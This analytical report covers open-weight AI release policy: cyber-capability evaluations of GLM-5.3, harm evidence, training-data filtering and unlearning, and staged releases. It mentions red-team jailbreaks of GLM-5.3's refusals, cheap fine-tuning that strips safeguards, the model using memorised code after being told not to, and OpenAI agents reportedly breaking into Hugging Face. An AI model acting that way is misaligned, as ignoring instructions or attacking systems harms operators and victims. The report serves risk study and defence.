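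CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) shows how quickly this happened. It includes results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the component of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of the component along with the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 stages, from crashing the component to running any code. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Because the benchmark gives partial credit, 21.4% does not mean that GLM-5.2 fully exploited one flaw in five. The gap between the two models was large, but one model generation later it had almost closed on Anthropic's test.

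Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a compatible result on 30 October, rating GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 longer attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a network, complete steps that depended on each other and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. Irregular first saw closed models begin to do this with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which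 implies that open-weight models lag by about eight months.

Counting a scenario as solved if the model finishes it at least once shows whether an attack is possible, but not how many runs failed. The model finished three of the 13 scenarios at least once and never finished the other ten. It can therefore match Mythos Preview at writing an exploit and still fail at most complete intrusions, because the exploit is only one part of an intrusion.

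The evaluators were more united about the safeguards, which they found too weak to prevent much misuse.

### Remembered code and other false signals

Irregular also looked into how GLM-5.3 got its answers. In one test, researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to support a conclusion the model had already reached. A model that remembers the original program can notice what the researchers changed. This doesn't help an attacker find flaws that have always been in a program, so results like these can overstate the danger.

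Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using remembered code, since the memory is in the weights. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced such code after the researchers told it not to, and used it to reach correct answers. Pogorelec notes that Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too. The comparison between open and closed models may still be valid if both benefit equally, but the raw score doesn't measure how often a model discovers new flaws.

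A demonstration on real software avoids much of this difficulty. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that it had used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so in the meantime anyone can read the fix and work out what was wrong. The model turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Such exploits work when the victim opens a malicious web page.

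This red-teaming shows that a patient outsider could get something dangerous from the downloaded model for a modest sum, but not how many people could have done it. Epoch AI's researchers knew where to look and how to set up the model, and they didn't have to lure anyone to the page, avoid detection or make money from the stolen files. Even so, the result is closer to harm than any of the benchmark scores, because the software was in ordinary use and updates reach users after a delay.

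### How far to trust the evaluators

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a finding that a free competitor is dangerous could help it win customers and influence regulators. That is a good reason to look for independent confirmation, but a weaker reason to doubt the 50 exploits, because Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as the first model with this ability and had little to gain commercially from reporting that a rival had nearly equalled it. The company's interest is a stronger reason to question its interpretation of the results, such as the statement by Fasano and colleagues that weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they add that defenders can benefit from the model too.

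CAISI, Japan's institute, Irregular and Epoch AI all confirmed that GLM-5.3 was strong for an open-weight model. None of them sells a competing model, but they do have other interests. CAISI is an agency of a government that is competing with China over AI, and Irregular has done evaluations for American laboratories. Still, they used different tests and agreed on the model's ability. The remaining dispute is over how much harm that ability causes.

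### Lambert's reply

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who has helped to train Ai2's open models and so is not neutral, published "The cyber risk discourse is broken". He wrote that more than a month after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. In Blanco's summary, no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to the model.

Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if somebody had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. In Lambert's view, security incidents would have increased faster than they already were, but the level of risk would not have changed suddenly. Some people had warned of crippled infrastructure, which was a testable prediction, and Lambert expected it to prove wrong.

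It is fair to ask anyone who forecasts disaster what would prove them wrong, because a warning that fits every outcome doesn't help a developer decide whether to publish. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects examples of such warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic was more careful in its own announcement, saying that the fallout from the spread of such abilities could be severe.

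The argument about April is less certain than the observation about September. Between the two dates, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, which they used to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 therefore faced programs that defenders had spent months examining with a comparable model. If that work prevented harm in September, an open release in April could have gone considerably worse. GLM-5.3's record can't settle this, because nobody has observed what happens when attackers get such a model before defenders do.

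### What a lack of reports proves

A lack of reports is evidence against harm only to the extent that harm would have been reported. Suppose each serious attack made with a model has a probability q of being publicly traced to it, independently of the others. The probability that n attacks produce no such report is then (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses invented values of q and gives the number of attacks needed for a 95% chance of at least one report.

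| Chance that any one attack is traced to the model | Attacks needed for a 95% chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If investigators trace half of the attacks that use a model back to it, a month without a report is strong evidence that there were few. If they trace one in a hundred, there could easily have been a hundred or more. The share traced is probably low for a downloaded model, because the publisher has no logs, the attacker has no reason to name the software, and a victim who finds an exploit on a server usually can't tell which model wrote it, if any did.

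A company can detect misuse of a model it hosts. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations. The company could report this because the attackers were working through its service. If the group had used an open-weight model, the victims might have had no explanation for the damage. Public lists of incidents will therefore overrepresent closed models relative to open ones, and a publisher should not compare the two counts as if both kinds of model were monitored in the same way.

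Lambert's observation is much stronger evidence against the most dramatic forecasts. If hospitals, banks and power companies were failing in large numbers, people would notice even if no one could name the model responsible. No such widespread failures had happened by early October. The lack of reported harm is therefore good evidence that GLM-5.3 did not cause a visible catastrophe in its first weeks, but poor evidence about fraud, extortion and theft on an ordinary scale. It also covers a short time, and criminals need to learn how to use a new tool. A careful intruder can stay in a network for weeks before anyone finds out.

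### Incidents after the first month

Later in October, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws, including ones known as PHP2Shell and GitLab, that some people called the month "Black October". On October 29, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert discusses both in the follow-up and cites a report that the specialists who respond to intrusions were under strain, but he does not attribute any of this to GLM-5.3.

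The number of disclosed flaws doesn't measure the number of attacks. Disclosures have risen partly because defenders are using AI to find and fix flaws, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system is working. The rise may also give attackers more to exploit before users install the updates, as Epoch AI's work on Firefox suggests. The theft from Binance is actual harm, but thefts have long been common in cryptocurrency, and Lambert rightly calls such thefts a bad indicator of whether new flaws are doing new damage to society.

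Lambert changed his position somewhat in response. He largely stood by his earlier article but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. The outcome he now describes is compatible with what some of his more careful opponents had predicted. The remaining disagreement is over whether defenders will keep up, and a few weeks of data cannot resolve that.

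*China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to contain them. This was the clearest attack by an AI system in 2026, and the attacking models were not open-weight. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast.

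Both are right about their own example. Hugging Face has expert staff who could set up a model during an emergency, and most ransomware victims do not. The episode is direct evidence that an open-weight model can help a capable defender, but it is one case and should count for no more than one attributed attack would as evidence that these models help attackers.

To get better evidence than anecdotes, researchers would have to choose their measures before a release. They could then compare trends before and after it in extortion payments, insurance claims, or flaws that criminals exploit before a fix is available. They could do this without identifying the model used in each case. These comparisons would not isolate one model's contribution when several come out around the same time, but they would make it harder for either side to explain away the result.

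### The harm from open image models

The harm from image models is documented, and it began soon after release. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and people adapted it to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of these and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal under UK law.

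The evidence is much better here than in hacking because the harmful product is visible. An analyst can examine an image, often recognise that a model made it, and find forum posts in which the makers discuss their software. Police can also find the model on a suspect's computer. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a man in Wisconsin with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of such images, relying partly on material from his laptop. The value of q in the table of invented figures is therefore much higher for this harm, and investigators could document it within months of its becoming common.

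No test of dangerous skills would have given much warning, because the image model only had to be easier to use than Photoshop to cause harm. It didn't have to outperform an expert or complete a difficult sequence of steps. On benchmarks of image quality, the same ability would have counted as progress. Most worst-case tests in biology and cybersecurity cover only catastrophic skills, and a publisher that tests only for those can miss harm that consists of many small crimes.

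Publishers have since learned to check what is in a model's training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed more than 1,000 instances of abuse material in LAION-5B, the public collection of image links used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, the organisation that built the collection, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Stability AI had begun filtering sexual images out of its training data with version 2 in late 2022, but many users stayed with the older model, which is the strongest practical reason to filter before the first release.

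In many countries it is a crime to create child sexual abuse images, so a developer that tests whether its model can produce them before release might break the law if it does. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let approved developers and child-protection organisations run such tests legally. Without such permission, a publisher can examine the training data and check whether the model can produce adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, so the publisher should treat that result as a warning.

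## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer whose tests give a worrying result can keep the weights private, publish a weaker model instead, or change what the model knows and then publish it. Keeping the weights private is the surest protection, but nobody outside benefits from the model. A weaker model is easy to supply, since many developers train several sizes anyway, but it is worse at everything, including legal work and programming, even if the only worry was the larger model's knowledge of virology.

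Changing what the model knows is the only one of these options that targets the danger itself. The best-studied method is data filtering, in which the developer removes text about a dangerous topic before training so the model has little chance to learn it. An attacker who trains away the model's refusals must then still supply the missing knowledge.

Developers filter the data before training and test the model afterwards. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter did not work, and may then have to train the model again. Developers therefore have to choose which topics to filter out before training, and the worrying test results from their previous model are probably the best guide.

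### Filtering step by step

The most detailed public account is *Deep Ignorance*, which EleutherAI published in August 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper led the work. EleutherAI had earlier argued that its models were safe to release because they were weak, and in this paper it looked for a protection that might still work in stronger models.

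The first step is to define the hazardous topic. The researchers borrowed a definition from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam of about 1,200 questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The exam comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. Using a harmless stand-in let the researchers publish their results, but nobody has shown the same results for dangerous material.

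Next, the developer flags suspicious documents. A language model listed roughly 6,000 telltale terms from the papers, and a simple program searched more than 400 million documents and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of the main training corpus passed.

The third step is to review the borderline cases, because a word list cannot distinguish a paper on modifying a virus from a leaflet on flu vaccination. The researchers trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents and used it to identify harmless documents among those flagged and return them to the training data. Flagging and reviewing together took less than 1% of the computation required to train the model, an amount within reach of even a small group.

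The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered text for one model and filtered text for the others, and kept everything else the same. The "strong" filter skipped the review and discarded every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main corpus. The "weak" filter treated the main corpus the same way but used the classifier in the last stage of training, which has more specialised text. This reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

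Finally, the developer tests both the dangerous skill and the ordinary ones. A model could score 46% on the exam by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and wrote a second version without options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The weak filter caused no notable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, while the strong one slightly lowered general knowledge scores. EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That may be true for general users, but a publisher whose users are biologists should test biology separately.

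Few developers publish this much about their filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data from the training text of a new language model, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for future work. Companies that mention filtering out weapons knowledge have generally not disclosed how much they removed or what difference it made.

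### How long the ignorance lasts

To imitate an attacker, the researchers trained the filtered models on the WMDP papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models learned some of the missing biology but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. Protections added after training failed more than ten times sooner. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles that contained no hazardous biology. This undid the added protections but did not change the filtered models' scores.

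Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier experiments but very little for an attacker. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the text the models were originally trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented processor time. They consider this enough to reverse the filter, a somewhat stronger claim than EleutherAI's own results support. Even if the true cost were five times as high, it would deter almost nobody.

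The need for suitable text might deter people. WMDP's papers and questions cost more than $200,000, and a collection of genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. For this reason, EleutherAI kept its filtered-out documents private. A group such as Ai2, which publishes all its training data on principle, should make an exception for the documents its filter removes, because they would give an attacker a ready-made collection of the text they need.

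Filtering failed a simpler test. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to use them when they were supplied. EleutherAI suggests that a model with a search engine offers limited extra help, because a person who can search could find the same papers. This is only partly convincing, since a beginner may not understand the papers. Browsing also helped gpt-oss in OpenAI's biology tests.

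The team also tried mixing false biology into the last stage of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' exam scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

### Replications and larger models

Anthropic reported a similar experiment in the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%, measured relative to chance, while its useful abilities held steady. So the basic effect does not depend on one laboratory's word list, though the model still had much of the harmful knowledge.

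Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether removing only the words and phrases about a dangerous subject is more precise than removing whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one-thirtieth of the computation. The model trained without medical words and phrases did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. It also scored near chance on two medical exams, while doing slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

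Filtering words also helped with refusal training, which a publisher may still want so that its model refuses questions on the missing topic instead of inventing answers. After the same training, the best word-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and handled everyday requests normally. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests nearly as often as medical ones.

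In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) partly solve the timing problem. They add small detachable modules to a model and steer most of what it learns about a sensitive subject into one of them. Deleting the virology module, for example, leaves a model much like one trained on filtered data. A developer could therefore test the complete model, delete the modules that look dangerous, and publish the rest, while keeping the full version on its own servers for vetted users. The developer still has to label the sensitive subjects before training, so the method doesn't help with dangers that nobody foresaw.

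Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects grew with size. Rathi and Radford found the same. This is encouraging because publishers most need the safeguard to work on large models. The evidence conflicts on whether larger models also resist retraining better. Rathi and Radford found that the attacker's work, as a share of the original training, shrank with model size, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that it grew. All the models in these experiments are less than a hundredth the size of Muse Spark Open.

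### Safeguards added after training

A publisher cannot filter the training data of a finished model, but it can try unlearning, which means further training to make the model bad at one topic while preserving its other abilities. Circuit breaking, the method EleutherAI used for comparison, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on that topic. Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail.

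None of these methods has held up well. The UK AI Security Institute reports that an attacker can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen examples. EleutherAI left one prominent tamper-resistant method out of its study because earlier testers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

Unlearning can seem very effective until someone attacks the model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared methods of removing medical knowledge from models with up to about a billion weights. The paper's own method filters medical documents out of the ordinary training data, but uses some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps for one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives the results for the largest model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the right answer, and the first two columns show how much higher it was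 than in an unfiltered model.

| Method | Added loss on medical questions | Added loss on biology questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up with the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering words | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with reverse steps during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

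Before any attack, the model that had gone through unlearning seemed to have the least knowledge of medicine, but it caught up after training on only 50% more text than the model with plain filtering needed. A publisher that tested the models only before an attack would have chosen the wrong method. The reverse steps made the attack 20 times longer and damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than unlearning did, which makes them the most promising addition to filtering so far. But the attack still needed only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's training, and Glarou and Jaggi themselves call such budgets small.

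Plain filtering lasted for 0.10 million tokens here and for more than 305 million in EleutherAI's study, but the two teams used different endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model could predict the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, which a model can probably do largely by picking up the vocabulary and style. EleutherAI used exam questions, which require knowledge of facts. The models, topics and filters also differed. A publisher that quotes a number of tokens as a measure of tamper resistance should also say what the attacker had achieved by that point.

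Combining methods helps a little. Circuit breaking stopped EleutherAI's filtered models from using biology supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. But no model in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the biology in the prompt.

### Viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genomes. It can write DNA sequences and estimate whether a mutation matters. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. As published, the model was nearly useless for predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect relationship.

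Leaving the viruses out of the training data gave the publisher a reason to think that the model would not help anyone design a dangerous virus, and the publisher could still release a powerful tool for the rest of biology. But it also made the model less useful to researchers with good reasons to study those viruses, such as those who develop vaccines or protect crops. Unlike a refusal, a gap in the training data affects these researchers and attackers alike.

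Later tests suggest that the exclusion is more of an inconvenience than a barrier. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on viral genomes. After 2,000 steps, or about 29 hours on one H100 processor, the correlation had risen to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses. Fine-tuning on some species in a genus took less than an hour to make the model good at predicting the genomes of another species in that genus. The improvement carried over much less well between genera, and in one of the two families tested it did not carry over noticeably. An exclusion should therefore cover whole families, since someone could otherwise fine-tune the model on relatives of a missing virus.

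Wei and colleagues also found useful signals in the model before any fine-tuning. They used laboratory measurements to fit a simple statistical formula to the model's internal activity, and the formula predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the protein model did. The published model therefore contained more knowledge than its poor answers showed.

These tests lacked a proper comparison because no version of Evo 2 was trained on the viruses. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained their own protein models, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained almost all the normal improvement in predicting mutations in non-viral proteins, but only about a third of it in viral proteins. At the largest size, however, retroviruses were the only viral family with a clear loss. An average across viruses can therefore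 hide that a filter has almost no effect on the virus that most worries the publisher.

The filtered models caught up after training on the missing proteins, which cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. An attacker would have no trouble finding this data, because protein sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering would have to be combined with controls on access to the models or to the sensitive data. Keeping new data on dangerous viruses out of public databases could make filtering more useful, though no single publisher can do this alone.

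### Facts and skills

Even training on permitted data can restore part of the ability that a filter removed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins, it recovered between a third and two-thirds of its lost ability with viruses, depending on the test, because it had become better at predicting mutations in general, including those in viruses.

Filtering should therefore work best when the dangerous knowledge consists of specific facts that appear in few documents and are hard to work out. Thinking Machines argues that much of biology is like this, because people learn reagents, conditions and results from experiments rather than by reasoning. But it concedes that a capable enough model might re-derive what the developer removed. The experiments so far used models too weak to show whether that would happen.

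Filtering has worked less well against bad behavior than against dangerous knowledge. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes got models that were easier to provoke into toxic output, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some abuse to recognize it. EleutherAI suggests that being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so there is nothing specific to remove. Results are mixed even for knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found the filtering in gpt-oss ineffective, and they think that how a developer filters may matter a great deal.

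Hacking is the hardest case because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and a developer can hardly remove programming from a model meant for programmers. Roland and colleagues gave cybersecurity its own module, but they filled it with research papers and left general code in the main model. Their result shows that a developer can make a model worse at predicting such papers, but not that the model would be worse at breaking into a computer. Breaking in also takes general competence, which every developer is trying to improve.

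Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for attacks, and the developer of a coding model can at least decline to do the same. Declining would probably delay the skill more than prevent it. If a coding model does alarmingly well in hacking tests, its developer should not expect a filter to make the weights safe to release, and has to decide who may use the model instead. In biology, a filter is cheap enough to include from the start. The developer should then repeat the worst-case test on the filtered model, giving the simulated attacker a web browser and the best relevant text the developer can find, and base the release decision on that score.

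## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that cannot filter out a dangerous skill, such as hacking in a coding model, can still control who gets the model first. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually, for example from a few security companies to paying customers and then to anyone who wants the weights. At each stage it decides whether to go further.

A stage can serve one or more of three purposes. The developer may learn how people misuse the model, defenders may get time to repair their systems, or the developer may keep the option to stop. A delay that does none of these only postpones the risk. The value of being able to stop is roughly a product:

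> harm avoided by stopping = p × d × s × H

Here p is the chance that the model has an unnoticed serious danger, d is the chance that the stage reveals it, s is the chance that the developer then withholds the weights, and H is the harm from publishing such a model. With invented values of 10%, 50% and 80% for the first three, the stage avoids 4% of H. If the developer has already decided to publish whatever the stage reveals, s is zero, and the stage avoids no harm in this way, however good the tests are. Defenders can still benefit from a head start, but only if they finish their repairs before it ends.

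### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early staged release was OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, saying it was concerned about malicious uses of the largest. It released the other versions over the next nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the version published |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million |
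| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. While it held back the larger versions, its staff watched public forums for signs of such misuse, and researchers at four universities and institutes studied the model under agreements with the company. OpenAI also built software to detect text generated by GPT-2.

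By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions on a ten-point scale. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector also recognised only about 95% of the largest version's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

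The Cornell ratings are a good example of the evidence a stage can provide, because they compared the next version with one already public. The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence, since a competent propagandist would not have discussed the work on a public forum. OpenAI also did not say in advance which findings would make it stop the release, so nobody can tell how bad the Middlebury result would have had to be to stop it.

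Critics objected from the first day. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Others complained that journalists had tried the full model before most researchers could. They also said that academics could not check OpenAI's claims without the weights, while anyone with enough money could train a similar model.

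They were right about the last point. Connor Leahy, who later co-founded EleutherAI, trained a copy that summer but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion weights, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI had released its 774-million version two days earlier and kept the largest back for another ten weeks. During those weeks OpenAI could still learn from its partners, but the public already had access to a model of that size.

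### The LLaMA leak

Meta staged its release differently for LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights that it announced on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case under a licence that forbade commercial use. Meta said these limits were meant to prevent misuse. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and someone else then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page.

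Meta asked websites to remove copies and kept approving researchers, but people who ignored its terms no longer needed approval. Within about a week, a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had written software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. When Meta introduced Llama 2 that July, it let anyone who accepted the licence download the weights, and said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first version.

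Approving fewer applicants would have helped more than vetting each one more carefully. If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but any programme large enough to serve a whole research field faces the same difficulty. Before sending out copies of the weights, a developer should therefore run the same worst-case tests it would run before publishing them.

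### GLM-5.3, August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company wrote in the model card that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that selected partners would get the model first, and that public release would follow in about two weeks, after Z.ai had completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told them he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

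| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces the model; vetted security partners use it in controlled settings |
| By 18 August | The model is available through a programming interface |
| 25 or 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights |

Sources give different dates for the release of the weights. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) reported on 29 August that Z.ai had announced the weights the night before. *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company Noze, dates the release to 25 August, three days before the deadline. The delay lasted between 11 and 14 days.

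#### What Z.ai checked

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names the partners as Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. By launch day, they had used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. These findings were useful to the makers of that software and showed that the model was powerful, but they did not measure how much the downloaded model would help a criminal.

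Z.ai says it added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before publishing the weights. The model card gives scores on sixteen benchmarks, three of them about hacking, but no results from safety tests. It doesn't state how often the model refuses malicious requests or whether anyone tested a version that doesn't refuse them. CAISI's assessment appeared about three weeks after the weights came out.

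Z.ai described three safeguards to the press: filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is in the weights. Z.ai had also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users but, as Axios noted, acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

The refusals that came with the model were weak. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of their simulated attacks, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is consistent with what other evaluators found. Whatever Z.ai strengthened during the delay, the public version's refusals still could not withstand an unsophisticated attacker.

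#### Whether a bad result could have stopped publication

In its public statements, Z.ai names no result that would have stopped the release. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), also by Noze, quotes the launch announcement: "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch". Reuters describes the release more conditionally, as following the assessments. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, likewise state that the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations, but a developer can finish an evaluation without the model passing it.

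Z.ai may have had a private limit, and it could have cancelled the release at any time before the upload, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have. The delay is best described as a head start for selected defenders, combined with an evaluation that may or may not have been able to change the decision.

The head start also did not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model in the same family. Z.ai released its weights while those of the main model were still due, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times, nearly five times as often as the full model. Without published safety results for Flash, it is unclear whether it needed a delay too, but a developer that releases one model in stages should explain why it does not do the same for related models.

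### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot AI had left a gap of about the same length a month earlier, for a different reason. In mid-July 2026 it launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and immediately opened it to the public on its own servers. In its launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), it promised the weights by 27 July. It said it was settling technical details with hosting companies and maintainers of open source software so that the model would run reliably everywhere.

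Moonshot had a sensible reason to wait, since existing software did not fully support K3's new internal design and the company was contributing code to vLLM, a popular program for running models. But the post gives no safety reason for the gap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page on Hugging Face counted down the days, hours and minutes to the release. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded that the weights arrived on the promised date.

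Moonshot had logs of how the public used the model during those eleven days and could have studied them for misuse. It may have done so, though the launch post doesn't mention it. American and British government institutes also tested K3 in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never ran arbitrary code on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models without safeguards averaged 20. That result supported releasing the weights, at least with respect to hacking. Moonshot's announcement did not make the release conditional on this or any other test.

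### The stages that Thinking Machines proposes

Thinking Machines' essay explaining its release of Inkling describes a longer series of stages and the purpose of each. The table adds what each stage could fail to uncover.

| Stage | Evidence it can yield | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted access for defenders | Which flaws the model finds, and how long repairs take | What criminals would do with it |
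| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | Whether customised models detect and block attacks, and how far training raises the model's abilities | Training that no vetted user would attempt |
| Access to internals for vetted researchers | How easily safeguards come off, and what the model can do without them | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |
| Monitored public access | Which kinds of misuse ordinary users attempt | People who stay away because the provider can see them |
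| Published weights | How people actually adapt and use the model, where this becomes visible | Private use; the developer can no longer stop |

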